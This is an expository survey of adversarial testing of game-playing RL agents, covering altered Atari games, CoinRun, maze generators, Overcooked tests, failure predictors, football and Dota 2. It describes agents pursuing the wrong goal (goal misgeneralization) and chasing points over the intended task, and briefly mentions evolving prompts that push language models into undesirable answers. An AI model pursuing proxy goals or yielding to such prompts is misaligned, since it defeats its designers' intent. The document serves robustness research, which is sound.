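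A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Random play scores about −20.6. An agent trained with PPO fell from 18 in the original game to −15 in the altered one. An agent trained with DQN, an older method that estimates the value of each possible action, fell from 19 to −15. An agent trained with IMPALA, which trains on many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

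An agent that saw simplified pictures of the objects instead of the full screen had its score drop from 19 to 17, so an agent can play the altered game well without retraining. Another agent's score fell from 19 to −20 even though it received a list of the objects and their positions, including the ball's, so difficulty seeing the ball can't explain its failure.

Pong has no levels for a generator to vary, but a program could still have searched for a change like this one. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which allows about 16,000 rules of the form "while this byte is positive, hold that one fixed", and a fast simulator could try them all. But the agent's score would also fall under the many rules that make the game unplayable, so someone would have to decide which changes were fair.

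### Easier games and a human control

If an agent does worse on a changed game, the change may have exposed a weakness or simply made the game harder. The escape-room experiment could not separate these explanations. Delfosse and colleagues addressed this by making the game easier, or at least no harder, and having people play it to check. If people do as well as before or better, added difficulty probably doesn't explain the agent's decline.

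HackAtari includes more than 200 variants of Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 32 of them, covering 17 games, after training the agents only on the original games. They compared six deep-learning methods and several kinds of agent that receive information about objects. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the variants.

The human study covered 15 of the games, with one variant each. The paper's main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants, while according to its appendix, 160 people finished and the analysis included 128 of them. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played the variant for 15 minutes.

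People improved on 13 of the 15 variants. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half of its performance (its score minus that of random play) on ten variants. The table shows average scores before and after the change in six of the games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
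| Freeway | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in ten games. Two of these, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, were the only games where people also got worse. The Bank Heist variant adds police cars that chase the player, so it may well be harder than the original. People improved in the other eight games.

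The human scores are better evidence for some games than for others. Everyone played the variant last, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and only eight or nine people played each game. Practice probably doesn't explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo, but it could explain the three-point gain in Pong. For Pong, the change itself is a stronger reason to think the variant is no harder.

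The study also doesn't show that people play the variants better than the agents do, because it compares each player's own scores before and after the change. In the altered Pong, people still lost by an average of 12 points, not much better than PPO's 15. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three quarters but was still seven times as high as that of the people, who were ordinary players with less than an hour's experience.

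If an agent scores lower after a game is made easier, it depended on something the change disturbed, but finding out what may take more tests. In Breakout, PPO did slightly better than usual when only the blocks turned red, so its problem was specific to the paddle and the ball rather than a general problem with unfamiliar colors.

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the position of stopped cars evidently affects how well agents play. PPO collapsed in one variant with stopped cars, but it scored 39, more than in the original game, in another labeled as stopping all the cars at the edge. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first variant and 11 in the second. The first variant alone would suggest that PPO relies on moving traffic, and a tester who had tried only one of the two would have reached the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

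The Kangaroo result has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo climbing to rescue her baby, but the original game also gives points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, which leaves them with little to do when the monkeys are gone. Putting fighting first is a failure only if the designer cared about the rescue rather than the points.

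### The coin that never moved

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels. The generator always put the coin at the end of the level, so even millions more levels would not have revealed that the agents tend to run past a coin placed elsewhere.

In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on their way past the coin, whereas agents that had lost these skills would have died or got stuck.

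Langosco and colleagues also define this distinction formally. They compare how probable the agent's path is under two models, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it reacts to what is in front of it in arbitrary but fixed ways. If the path is more probable under the first model and the reward is low, they count the behavior as goal misgeneralization. They checked the definition on paths they constructed in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a random walk. This calculation quickly becomes impractical for complex games, so testers mostly have to judge by watching.

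Moving the coin showed that the agents were not simply after it, but they might have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. These two goals also lead to the same behavior in every training level, so Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

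The agent also has a critic, which learns to predict future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and testing the agent's behavior alone would not have revealed this.

In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there.

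People proposed some of these tests before the agents existed. Matthew Barnett described the one with keys and chests on an online forum in 2019, and Evan Hubinger proposed a maze where the goal is always in the same place during training. They reasoned from what the training would hold constant, without having watched an agent fail. A designer who knows how an agent was trained can therefore sometimes find a weakness without feedback from the agent.

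However, Langosco and colleagues also changed the training levels in the maze and key experiments so that the weakness could arise. Their results show that people who know of a gap in an agent's training can predict what it will learn, but not how often such guesses are right about agents trained for another purpose. The Pong test is better evidence on that point because nobody had designed the game to mislead an agent.

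In CoinRun, the gap was easy to fix once someone had identified it. Agents went for the coin far more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

If 2% is enough in CoinRun, an adaptive generator might need much less, because it can find the few levels that expose the wrong goal and train the agent on them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze tasks. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. When the wrong goal is the top left corner, most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

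In theory, a generator that seeks out high regret would work however low the rate is. As in Dennis and colleagues' guarantee for PAIRED, an agent that can see the whole level would, with ideal training, have almost no regret on any level the generator can produce, so the agent couldn't ignore the cheese.

Real generators first have to come across a distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, as they made these levels rarer.

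In the corner task, domain randomization needed a rate of about 1 in 10, while both regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 in 100 and some versions did so at lower rates. In a second task, the cheese was usually on a dish and the wrong goal was the dish. Domain randomization needed only 1 in 100 in this task, and the regret-based methods again succeeded at rates where it failed. The most robust version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, remained robust in all three tasks even at 1 in 100,000.

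A training run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million random levels, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 of them are distinguishing. ACCEL can make many more from these because its edits move walls and the agent's starting point but leave the cheese where it is. Under domain randomization at a rate of 1 in 100, the agent trains on about 16,000 distinguishing levels in the corner task and still learns to go to the corner.

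Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve every level, which is rarely available outside simple mazes. The practical alternative is to estimate regret from the highest return the agent has had on a level, as in prioritized level replay. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the third task, a version of keys and chests. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. The estimated regret therefore stays low, and the generator doesn't keep the levels it should.

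If the random generator produces no distinguishing levels, agents learn the right goal only if ACCEL's edits can create some, for example by moving the cheese. Someone has to allow such edits, but they don't have to guess the particular weakness, because they could let the program vary everything in the level format. This would not have helped in Pong, where the change that exposed the weakness was to the opponent's behavior.

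Once a person has named the suspected cue, a program can also test it more thoroughly than a person drawing levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze, changing only the position of the cheese. Some of the more robust agents still failed to collect the cheese in certain positions. A tester who drew only two or three mazes could easily have missed these failures.

As in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the researchers designed the tasks to encourage the agent to learn the wrong goal. In the dish task, for example, the agent's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. Each method's failure rates are therefore specific to these tasks.

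### Unit tests for a cooking partner

When an agent has to cooperate with a person, the person's behavior can expose a weakness, just as the level can. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Researchers usually judge collaborative agents by their average reward with simulated partners.

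Automating the search for failures is hard here because a program controlling the partner could make it block the delivery counter, which would keep the score at zero whatever the agent did. Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output the program should give.

They began by listing situations that an agent might handle badly, such as a partner who has stopped playing or a counter covered in stray objects. They turned each into specific starting positions where a person could easily say what the agent should do, and discarded the few where the right action was debatable. They then watched trained agents play, played with them, and added tests for the problems they noticed. They do not say how many tests came from the initial list and how many from watching or playing with the agents.

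The resulting list has ten kinds of test. In one, the agent is holding the wrong object and has to put it down. In another, it is blocking a partner who keeps trying to deliver a soup, and has to move out of the way. Each kind has several versions with slightly different positions, because a trained agent may pass one version and fail another for no obvious reason.

To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran them on a hand-written planning program for the game. It passed 86% of the tests of unusual kitchens, 95% of those involving the partner's behavior and 75% of those that require remembering what the partner has done. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall. The program serves a similar purpose to the human players in the Atari study, but its results show only that the tests can be passed, not that people would find them easy.

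The tests and the average reward sometimes led to opposite conclusions. One training method started episodes from positions that had occurred in games between two people, instead of the usual starting position. Agents trained this way did better on the tests, but their average reward was no higher, and with one type of simulated partner it was lower. A researcher who looked only at the reward would have rejected a method that made the agents better at handling unusual situations.

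This is evidence that handwritten tests reveal problems that an average score hides. It is weaker evidence that people find failures a generator would miss, because Knott and colleagues did not compare their tests with randomly generated kitchens. A generator could easily scatter plates over the counters, but it would be less able to specify what the agent should do next, which was much of what people contributed. A low score may not show that the agent responded badly, because the two players share the score and the partner may be at fault.

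### Writing rules about an agent's predictions

People can also look for weaknesses in an agent's reasoning if the agent plans in a form they can read. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software, to an agent that plays a strategy game called Tug of War. Each player buys troops that march along two lanes toward the other player's bases. Before each purchase, the agent uses a learned model to predict the state of the game 30 seconds and then a minute ahead for various choices.

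Lam and colleagues' tool lets a tester write a rule that describes an impossible or suspicious prediction, then finds every prediction that matches it. For example, a base can never regain health, so any prediction that a base's health will increase is an error. Other rules check whether the agent's predictions stay consistent when the program swaps the two lanes or the two players.

The agent's developers tried the tool on one game that the agent had lost. The agent usually won 80% to 90% of its games against several opponents, so its average results looked good. In the lost game, it made 103,520 predictions about what would follow from a choice. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, it predicted that the health of one enemy base would go up.

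Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning then took a half-hour tutorial and used the tool for up to an hour and a half each. They had never seen the game or the agent. They wrote 126 rules, of which 98 were correct, 12 described situations that were suspicious but possible, and 16 were based on a misunderstanding of the game. Each rule took about five minutes, close to the time per level in the escape-room experiment. A single rule can check a hundred thousand predictions.

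About two thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from the examples the students had received. The most common kind concerned violations of cause and effect, such as troops appearing when no building could have produced them. Some students found that the agent predicted a chance of victory after the game was lost, which surprised the researchers.

One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly checking the limits of a few quantities one after another. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the 15 types of error the researchers identified. The first student's approach would be easy to automate, and Lam and colleagues suggest that the tool could generate variations of a rule automatically.

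A prediction that breaks a rule doesn't necessarily make the agent lose the episode, because it may concern a move the agent would never choose. The developers did not show that the errors they found had caused the defeat. Testing this would require setting up a game in which the agent's choice depends on the faulty prediction and seeing whether it loses. The method also doesn't work for agents that act without planning, or that plan in terms people can't read.

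## Machine search for levels on which an agent fails

The students who wrote rules for the Tug of War agent had to think of each kind of error themselves. A search program does not need to be given kinds of error if it can use the agent's results to choose which levels to try next. The program that moves one wall at a time in the toy maze can do this because the agent takes longer as a pocket forms. But when the only result is pass or fail and the agent almost always passes, nearly every change to the level leaves the result the same, and the program has no more guidance than a random sampler.

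### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues addressed this problem by learning from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often and, they assumed, in related ways. They tested the method on the simulated human body, where a level is the starting pose, and on a simulated racing car, where a level is the shape of the track and a failure is a collision with a wall. The poses came from recordings in which another agent had stayed on its feet, so it should be possible to stay upright from any of them.

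1. While the agent trains, the program records each level, how far training had got, how much random noise was in the agent's actions, and whether it failed. It ignores the start of training, when the agent fails very frequently.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. The program draws a batch of random candidates from the generator, 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, and the network scores them all without running the agent.
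4. The finished agent plays the candidate with the highest score. If it doesn't fail, the program draws a new batch.

Drawing a new batch of levels each time gives some protection against the possibility that the predictor is wrong about which level is riskiest. With a perfect predictor, the fastest method would be to find the single riskiest level and run the agent on it repeatedly.

The table shows how many episodes each method needs on average to produce one failure. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents per task, and the figures are for the median agent, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

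| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Levels the agent failed in training | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Retesting an agent on the levels it failed during training takes almost no extra work, but it can miss every remaining failure. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all the poses from which it had fallen in training, but it still fell from others. The driving agents had trained on sharper turns than the test tracks contain, so fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed could have appeared in the test, and the finished agents passed all of those.

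In the driving task, the predictor cut the average time to find a failure from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, after five minutes of training. In the humanoid task, it cut the time from 77 hours to six minutes, after 70 minutes of training. Suppose a person could pose the humanoid in 4.8 minutes, the time it took to draw an escape-room level. The person would find a first fall as quickly as the predictor, including its training time, if about one in 16 poses made the agent fall. To keep up after that, the person would need four in five poses to make it fall.

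Earlier versions of the agent are useful because the program only needs to rank the levels. Suppose the probability of failure is g(θ) × k(v), where g depends only on the level θ and k only on the version v of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it gives the network 100 times as many failures per episode to learn from, and the network learns g that much faster. The network's estimate of k for the final version may be badly wrong, but this error changes every level's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

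Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in completely different ways from earlier agents. An early agent in the toy maze might bump into walls of every kind, while the finished one gets stuck only in pockets. A network that learned mainly from the early collisions might rank levels by how many walls they have.

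### What the predictor cannot reach

Uesato and colleagues required every candidate to come from the generator, whereas earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents could use inputs unlike anything in training. Any failure their method finds could therefore also have turned up in ordinary random testing, and the method would not have discovered that the CoinRun agents ignored the coin.

Very rare levels are also hard to find, because the generator has to produce a level before the predictor can score it. Picking the riskiest of n random candidates can raise the failure rate at most n-fold, however good the predictor is. For a humanoid agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, a perfect predictor choosing among 10,000 poses would still need at least 11 episodes on average, so the 33 that the actual predictor needed is fairly close to the limit. Scoring a candidate is quicker than playing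 it, and with ten times as many candidates, the median dropped to 11. But the 20-tile puzzle appears in about one random level in 10¹², so only about one in 100 million batches of 10,000 levels would include it.

So the predictor removes much of the advantage that people have on slow simulators. People still have an advantage on levels that the generator never or almost never makes.

### Estimating a failure rate from chosen levels

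An agent that fails on one in five of the riskiest tracks may fail on one in a thousand ordinary ones. Uesato and colleagues recover the ordinary rate by importance weighting, which counts each failure for less if the search made that level more likely. If P(θ) is the probability that the generator produces a level and Q(θ) the probability that the tester chooses it, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

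p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(θᵢ) / Q(θᵢ)] cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in test i and 0 if it did not.

In the toy maze, about one random level in 70 has a notch that traps the agent. Suppose a tester uses notched levels for half the tests, and the agent fails on all of these and no others. A notched level is now 35 times as likely as before, so each failure counts as 1/35. In 100 tests, the agent fails about 50 times. These failures add up to 50/35, and dividing by 100 gives 1/70, the correct failure rate on random levels.

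The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives every level where the agent could fail some chance of being chosen, and a good Q only makes it less noisy. The best Q is proportional to P(θ)√f(θ), where f(θ) is the agent's probability of failing on level θ, so a level four times as risky as another gets twice as many tests relative to its natural frequency. In practice, the program draws a random level, looks up its predicted risk and keeps it with probability equal to the square root of that risk.

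This estimator needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. In the humanoid task, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also used it to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those, while the new estimator picked out a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not a safe choice.

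The estimate will still usually be too low if the network gives very low scores to levels on which the agent fails, because a limited number of tests will usually include none of those levels. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

Human-made levels can't supply such an estimate, because nobody knows Q, the probability that a given person asked for a hard maze will draw a particular one. A thousand drawings would not reveal it, since hardly any two would be identical. The generator also could never produce some of the drawings, so P is zero for them and a failure on one would add nothing to the total. If an agent fails on 80 of 100 human-made levels, its failure rate on random levels could be one in ten or one in a billion.

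A person's idea can contribute to an estimate if it is turned into a rule that a program can check, such as "there is a notch on the straight line from A to G". The tester can then measure how often random levels satisfy the rule and how often the agent fails on a sample of those that do. The product of these two rates is the part of p that this weakness accounts for.

Some level formats let designers specify a family of levels rather than a single level. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack. In MiniHack, a short text file can specify two rivers of lava, water or ice in random places, two random monsters, and trees on 5% of the floor. The designer uses the file to choose which features a level can contain and to set the probabilities of the details left to chance.

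### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

Ruderman and colleagues searched directly for mazes where their agents performed badly, instead of learning a predictor. The agents explored these 3D mazes in first-person view. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that the search used derivative-free optimization to minimize the agent's expected reward. This method tries different mazes and compares the results, which requires no knowledge of how the agent's network computes its choices.

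The agent rarely fails on most mazes, but on a small number it fails almost every time. Random sampling almost never produces these mazes, so they have almost no effect on the agent's average score. A search guided by expected reward is better at finding them than one that uses only pass or fail results, because it can build on a maze where the agent fails 30% of the time to reach one where it always fails.

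The researchers could then remove many walls from the mazes they had found, and the agents still failed most of the time. In the toy maze, a program could do this simplification. Suppose a random level with nine walls traps the agent. The program removes one wall, reruns the agent, and puts the wall back only if the agent now gets through. After nine runs, the only walls left are one ahead of the agent, one above it and one below it. This simplified level shows the weakness more clearly than the seven-by-seven maze with the hand-drawn pocket.

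This suggests that machines as well as people can find failures that are simple enough to understand. A search may well begin with a cluttered level, but much of the clutter is unrelated to the failure and can be removed without any insight into the agent. Someone still has to look at the remaining walls and explain what is wrong. That is easy with three walls on the grid, but it could be harder in a 3D maze, which looks simple on a map that the agent never sees.

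Ruderman and colleagues also found that failures transfer between agents, even those with significantly different network architectures. When several different networks fail on the same maze, the cause may be something they share, such as the mazes they trained on, and is probably not a quirk of one network. Because failures transfer, a tester could search for mazes that cause failures with a small, fast agent and then try them on one that takes more compute to run.

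Machine search can also continue after human-made tests stop revealing failures. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) generates mazes for an agent trained with ACCEL. The paper compares agents from four training runs and selects one that always reached the goal in Labyrinth, SixteenRooms and a third standard maze, LargeCorridor. The agent gets 648 steps per maze, enough for an optimal agent to finish any solvable maze on the 16-by-16 grid, so a timeout in a solvable maze is a failure of the agent.

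A search may find no failures because it was too weak. Kohli and colleagues point to image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks and then got essentially every image wrong under stronger ones. The same caution applies when a group of people tries to defeat an agent and gives up.

### Searching for many different failures

A search that keeps only the level where the agent does worst may find the same weakness repeatedly. Quality-diversity algorithms avoid this by sorting levels into categories and keeping the worst one in each. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used such an algorithm in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated football with 11 players a side. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and easily beat earlier learned teams.

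A level here is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the ball and 20 players. The goalkeepers stay near their goals. Play lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and ends as soon as either team scores.

The program divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It also has 51 reference teams, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. For each combination of cell and reference team it stores one level, up to 8,160 in all. It starts with random positions, then repeatedly picks a stored level, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret of the new level as

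V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

The first term is the reference team's average result against TiZero from that position, counting 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. The second is TiZero's result when it takes the reference team's place against a copy of itself. The new level replaces the one already stored for the same reference team and the ball's new cell if the new level's difference is larger.

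On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference teams. After the search, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero on about 90% of the stored levels. The reference team scored about 70% of the time, and in most of the other cases neither team did. The program found high-regret levels for every part of the field.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested where the improvement came from by running a version that drew a new random position each time but still kept the best level per category. This version did about as well as the full method at first, then fell behind. Evidently, a small change to a position where the agent does badly is more likely than a new random draw to produce one where it does even worse.

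Some of the estimated regret may be due to chance, because the program plays each pairing only four times per level and is likely to keep a level that gets a high score by luck. Gilewicz and colleagues' remedy, scoring the selected levels on a second batch of episodes, would show how much the estimates shrink. But chance alone doesn't explain the advantage over the simpler version, because that version also kept its highest scores.

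Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranking levels and described what TiZero did wrong:

- It passed to players who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick.
- From some positions, its players shot into their own goal.
- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow player could walk past three of them and score.
- It shot from narrow angles when a small move toward the center would have given it a better chance.
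- It often kept the ball when a teammate was in a better position to score.

A program found the positions that expose these easily understood failures, but people chose to sort levels by the position of the ball and grouped the results by cause. Sorting by ball position spreads the search over the field but doesn't separate one weakness from another. A tester who knows football would probably have thought of the offside rule and could have set up a test for it in minutes, but the own goals would have been much harder to guess.

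The reference teams also help check that the levels are fair. If a weaker team scores from a position where TiZero does not, scoring from there is possible. But the search can't find a mistake that all 51 teams make, and 48 of them are earlier versions of TiZero that probably share many of its habits. The bots were useful because they regularly passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero seemed never to have learned to do.

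Uesato and colleagues train a predictor on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, then use it to predict where the final agent will fail. Samvelyan and colleagues instead look for levels where an earlier version does better than the final one. Their method is therefore suited to finding skills that the agent lost during training, which the predictor would tend to miss because it learns from old failures.

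It is uncertain how much these failures matter in real matches, because the search can move 20 players to places where they would hardly ever be during a game. It also doesn't give a failure rate, since it has no probability for each position. Another chapter of Samvelyan's thesis applies the same approach to language models, evolving prompts that make them give undesirable answers.

### Language models as level designers

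In all these searches, people decided in advance what a level consists of, whether track points, walls or players' coordinates. A language model that writes the code for generating levels can add things that nobody listed. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote both the environments and the policies that act in them as Python programs. The environments were mazes, a 2D navigation game and a driving simulator with traffic and pedestrians.

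In each round, the model writes several policies for the newest environment, and the system keeps the one with the highest success rate. It then tests every policy so far in every environment so far, with 100 episodes per pair. From the results it calculates how often to use each policy so that the success rate in the worst environment is as high as possible. If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, it chooses the shares aᵢ that maximize

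minⱼ Σᵢ aᵢmᵢⱼ.

Finally, the model writes several altered versions of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture of policies succeeds least often.

Suppose policy A succeeds 100% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, while policy B succeeds 40% and 80%. Using A for a third of the episodes and B for the rest gives a 60% success rate in both environments, and no other mixture has a better worst case. In a new environment that defeats only A, the mixture's success rate can be as high as 67%, while in one that defeats both it is zero. The selection therefore favors environments that expose weaknesses the policies share. Keeping the old policies in the mixture also stops the system from forgetting how to handle earlier environments.

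This resembles a person designing levels and testing them on the agent. The language model proposes changes that are likely to make sense, and test results determine which are kept. In the mazes, the changes included larger grids, more walls, and locked doors whose keys the agent had to fetch and use in the right order. A program that only moves walls could not have added the doors. Later versions of the model's code could also control where a maze's bottlenecks were and checked that the maze was solvable, improvements that a human programmer might make.

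A program can therefore use some of the knowledge that seemed to set human designers apart. The people who made the escape-room levels knew what tools are for and could build a level around a solution. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about keys, doors and puzzles, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest of these models.

It is less clear that such a model can predict what a particular agent has failed to learn. Larger grids and longer chains of keys are harder for almost any policy, so a falling success rate doesn't show that the model found a specific flaw like the one the researchers found with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Running an unrelated policy of similar strength in the same environments would be one way to check. If it failed just as often, the environments would just be hard in general.

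Because the system selects levels on which the agent rarely succeeds, it also needs a way to exclude impossible ones. Sygkounas and colleagues wrote checks by hand to filter these out of the mazes, and suggest that future versions could use regret instead.

The policies in *COvolve* are written programs, so they are not reinforcement learning agents. A program with no instructions for locked doors will fail at the first one, and a designer can predict this from the code, as with the rule-based Angry Birds programs. But the system chooses environments by success rate alone, so the same procedure could test a neural network if each episode ran fast enough.

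A comparison of machine search with people would have to give both sides the same agent and the same number of test runs. Uesato and colleagues, like Samvelyan and colleagues, compared their searches with random testing and simpler searches, while Sygkounas and colleagues emphasize a comparison between ways of keeping old policies. None of these comparisons shows whether a person with the same feedback would have found weaknesses the program missed.

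## People playing against trained agents

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment and changes it with every move, whereas a maze stays the same while an agent moves through it. A person who looks for a trick that beats the agent is therefore designing an adversarial environment during play, and immediately sees how the agent responds.

The game-playing agents described here learned by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. Self-play takes the place of a procedural generator by supplying as many opponents as the agent needs, but they all play more or less as the agent does.

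Unlike a level designer, who can put anything on the map, a player can reach only positions that the agent's own moves allow. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) present a Go position, drawn by one of them, in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, lost 40% of its games as Black when it played itself from that position. The position is quite unlike those in real games, so it would be little use to an opponent starting from an empty board.

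Losing to a person is weaker evidence of a flaw than failing on a solvable level, because the person may simply be the better player. Wang and colleagues therefore look for cases where a weak player beats the agent, even though the agent beats strong players who beat the weak one. A single win may also be luck, so it matters whether people can repeat it. Repeating a win is harder than rerunning an agent on a saved level, because the agent may reply differently to the same trick.

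### Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams fight to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along fixed lanes past defensive towers. The full game has five players per team, but OpenAI began with a bot for one-on-one play. On August 7, 2017, the bot won eight of nine games against three strong players, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

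The bot's one loss was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. OpenAI had limited training to a few dozen lists of items that did not include Pajkatt's, so the bot had never faced an early wand. As with the coin in CoinRun, the training generator could not produce the situation that revealed the weakness. OpenAI then added Pajkatt's list to the training.

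Three days later, the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see it, which keeps the opponent's wand from charging. The developers had not known about this rule. A semi-professional who tested the bot surprised another top player with a strategy he had learned from it.

OpenAI then let visitors at a gaming event play over 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The successful methods were of three kinds:

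- Players got newly arrived creeps to chase them, again and again, until dozens were following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- Players bought two cheap items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and used the lead to kill it again.
- Several very good players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The first two look like weaknesses, while the third may just be skill. OpenAI does not report how many of the games people won, so we can't estimate how often attempts succeeded. It wrote that it could fix these problems the same way as the wand, but moved on to the five-player game without reporting a fix.

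OpenAI (2018) reports that its five-player agent, OpenAI Five, won a public match in August 2018 but lost the third game, after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. In picking the heroes, the audience acted more like level designers than opponents. Even a perfect player may have had little chance with those heroes, so the loss is weak evidence of a flaw in the agent.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the agent won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. However, 3,140 of its wins were games that people abandoned, some before play began. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

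At least one strategy worked repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. These counts can't all be right, because with 29 winning teams they would add up to at least 44 wins, more than the 42 reported. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the ten-game streak to consistent split-pushing, in which players attack in separate places instead of fighting as a group. Berner and colleagues describe an agent that relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have exploited a real weakness. Skill alone probably doesn't explain ten straight wins, since the agent had just beaten the world champions twice.

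Unusually, OpenAI counted the failed attempts in the arena as well as the successful ones. Fewer than 1% of the teams won. But the average team played only 2.3 games, which left little time to find a weakness and learn to exploit it, and many teams were probably playing for fun. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a few determined teams could find in a month.

### A weakness that a program found in KataGo

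In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

People had found several weaknesses in Go programs before Wang and colleagues began their work. For example, programs misjudged ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early and that can run across the whole board. David Wu, KataGo's developer, fixed this by giving the network the output of a separate ladder-reading routine. For other weaknesses, he changed the starting positions of self-play games. The release notes for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describe networks trained with 5% to 10% of their data from human games and other outside sources, used as starting positions or "hints". A hint makes the program look closely at a good move that it might otherwise ignore.

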